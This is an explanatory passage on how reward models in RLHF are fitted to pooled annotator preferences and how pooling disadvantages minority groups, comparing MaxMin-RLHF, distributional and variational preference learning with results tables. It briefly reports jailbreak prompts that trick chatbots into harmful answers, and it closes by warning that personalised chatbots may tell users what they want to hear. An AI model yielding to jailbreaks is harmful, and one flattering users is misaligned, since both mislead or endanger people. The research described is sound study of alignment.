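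In the health-cost case, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, but some gap of this kind would arise even if cost measured need in the same way for both groups. This is because any score is a noisy measure of need, and Black patients had more chronic conditions on average. Comparing the costs of patients with the same number of chronic conditions gives stronger evidence that cost under-records Black patients' need. The number of conditions is also a noisy measure of need, so noise alone would make Black patients *more* expensive than White patients with the same number, but they cost $1,801 less. Noise therefore cannot explain the difference, and cost must under-record Black patients' need relative to the number of conditions. The diagnoses could instead overstate Black patients' illness, but their worse blood sugar, blood pressure and kidney function make this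 unlikely.

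## Language models trained on pooled human preferences

Chatbot developers face both a hidden outcome and hidden groups. They want a language model, a program that generates text, to give good answers, but nobody can measure directly how good an answer is. So they show people, called annotators, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually fit the reward model to all the choices pooled together, ignoring who made each one.

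### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

This is a logistic regression on the difference in reward. In practice a large neural network computes the rewards, but fitting still minimises the average log loss over all the choices.

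Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. If $p$ is the model's probability that A wins, the average loss is $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The fitted difference in reward is therefore $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. A system that maximises reward gives everyone A, so 30% always get the answer they like less. With a split of 51% to 49%, the difference is only 0.04, but the system still gives everyone A.

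Developers usually soften this by subtracting from the reward a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original language model. The best trained model then multiplies the original odds of A by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the original model gave A and B equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives A more than 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, it gives everyone A 70% of the time, so people who want B get it only 30% of the time.

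*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) stresses that this happens even when each group is perfectly consistent. The reward model cannot detect that consistency, because the data would look the same if every annotator were undecided and picked A 70% of the time. As in mixture regression, telling the two cases apart requires several choices from each person, so the developer has to record who made each choice.

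### What pooled fitting computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. To see why, write $p(a,b)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_a$ to zero gives

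$$\sum_{b\ne a} p(a,b)=\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} .$$

The left side is proportional to the Borda count, and the right side is larger for answers with higher rewards. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can assign any reward to any answer.

The Borda count amounts to a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more than two, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its count is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its count is 0.7. B gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to it. Without C in the data, A would win, so which group gets its favourite can depend on which other answers the developer included.

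The fit also doesn't depend on how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers the benefit by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, which least squares fitted to ratings of benefit would find. The fit to pairwise choices gives the information a reward of $\log(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$ relative to leaving it out. As when minimising absolute error, a person's influence does not grow with the size of their loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

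Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and

$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large variance suggests that something missing from the model, such as the annotator's identity, affects the choice.

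They tested this on data in which some choices reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. They also used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its estimated range cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can detect that people disagree but can't identify who prefers what, so it still could not give B to the 30% who want it.

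### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply minimax fitting to hidden groups of annotators:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to its own annotators, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.
4. Train one language model for everyone, at each step raising the reward of the group whose average reward is lowest.

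Steps 2 and 3 are a version of the EM algorithm that places each annotator entirely in one group.

They first used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences, to show how a pooled reward model fails. The last column of the table gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
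|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The weighted average is almost the same in the first and last rows, although accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and compared its answers with those of the original model. Averaged across three pairs of opposing groups, the minority preferred the new answers 57% of the time with MaxMin-RLHF, and 45% with pooled training on data in which the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. However, the researchers seem to have trained the MaxMin model on equal amounts of data from each group. Pooled training on equal amounts scored 53%, and with only 50 test prompts per pair, the remaining four-point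 difference could be due to chance.

Step 4 also has a problem that does not arise with squared error. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards fits its choices equally well. But the addition can change which group counts as worst off, and therefore which answers the language model learns to give. The developer has to choose a convention for putting the groups on a common scale. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with individual users by replacing an answer's reward with its average probability of being preferred to other answers. This probability always lies between 0 and 1.

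Small groups are also difficult because each reward model is trained only on its own group's data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with known groups. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.59, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true rewards. Their alternative learns a common set of features from everyone's data and each group's weights on those features from that group's data, an approach similar to partial pooling. It scored 0.73 at a 20% share and 0.69 at 1%. On school mathematics problems, it did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority's share was 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%.

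### A latent variable for each user

A chatbot can also give different answers to different people. In variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, each user has a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers that describes their preferences. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's choices and produces a probability distribution $q(z)$. The reward model then scores an answer given $z$. Training maximises

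$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is higher when $z$ helps explain the user's choices. The second penalises, with strength $\gamma$, how far $q$ moves from a standard distribution $p$ that is the same for everyone. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their $z$ without refitting. The answers provide evidence about which group the user belongs to, which mixture regression lacked for a new person.

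The original test of variational preference learning used simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and left out pairs of answers on which the two groups agreed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a reward model trained on pooled preferences.

Later studies tried the method on newer models with 8 billion parameters. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) again simulated the users. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used real choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of good answers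 in which only one met a particular user's needs.

| Test data | Pooled reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Simulated users, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 68.3% | 54.9% |
| PRISM participants | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Personal needs, arts | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| Personal needs, lifestyle | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| Personal needs, society | 60.9% | 67.0% |

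The large advantage in the original test mostly disappeared. Kim and Kim trace the failure with four types to *posterior collapse*. If the encoder ignores the choices and produces the standard distribution for everyone, the penalty is zero and the reward model becomes a pooled fit. This happened at every penalty strength they tried. Their remedy is to invent an opposite for each user, with every choice reversed, and train the encoder to give the two opposite values of $z$. Accuracy with four types then rose to 62.2%. Collapse is not the whole explanation, though, because with two types $z$ did vary between users and accuracy still did not improve. (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, a 2026 paper on simulated control tasks, reports that training of the original method broke down numerically in two of its environments.)

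In the comparison on real users, the pooled model had an advantage because it could learn from thousands of people who had made too few choices for personalisation. A developer who pooled preferences would have the same advantage. In the tests of personal needs, variational preference learning clearly beat the pooled model on two of three subjects, but a general-purpose reward model of the same size, with no information about the user, did about as well or better on all three (66.6%, 67.0% and 71.9%). None of these tests shows how the method would work in much larger models. Ryan and colleagues tested other methods at 70 billion parameters but lacked the hardware to include this one.

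### Few choices and unfamiliar users

As in mixture regression, members of a smaller group are harder to recognise, so the system needs more choices from them. Suppose there are two types of user choosing between two answers, and each user picks their own type's favourite 80% of the time. If 30% of users belong to the minority type, a user who picks that type's favourite once has a 63% probability of belonging to it, and after three such choices the probability is 96%. If only 10% belong to it, the probabilities are 31% and 88%.

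Real preferences do not come in two known types, and real users make few comparisons. The median user made 7 in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that another method, which trains a network to predict preferences from examples, adapted well to new users after 30 to 300 choices, but those users were simulated and perfectly consistent. The benefit of personalisation also depends on how much people disagree. On a set of text summaries where each annotator agreed with the majority vote at least 81% of the time, most personalised methods did about as well as a pooled model.

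More choices from the annotators may not help a user who differs from all of them. If annotators differed only in how much detail they wanted, the reward model would have no basis for learning how much a new user values humour. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that annotators' preferences must vary in ways that can change which answer the system recommends, and that demographic variety does not guarantee this. Recruiting annotators from more countries therefore helps only if their preferences differ in such ways.

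### When one answer must serve everyone

A public notice is the same for every reader, so its author has to choose between the groups or find a compromise. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This worked because the two wishes were compatible. A harder case is one where 70% of people prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and there are no other options. If each group gets a reward of 1 for its favourite and 0 otherwise, and the system can vary its answer, which a single printed notice cannot, MaxMin-RLHF gives each answer half the time. The minority then gets its favourite 50% of the time instead of never, but the share of people who get their favourite falls from 70% to 50%.

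Developers may also want some answers, such as refusals to help with dangerous requests, to be the same for everyone. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning tests and fitted it further to individual users. Its scores on those tests fell by up to 20% after fitting to data where users disagreed strongly, but hardly changed after fitting to the summaries, where users mostly agreed. Ryan and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on one person's choices may learn to tell that person what they want to hear.
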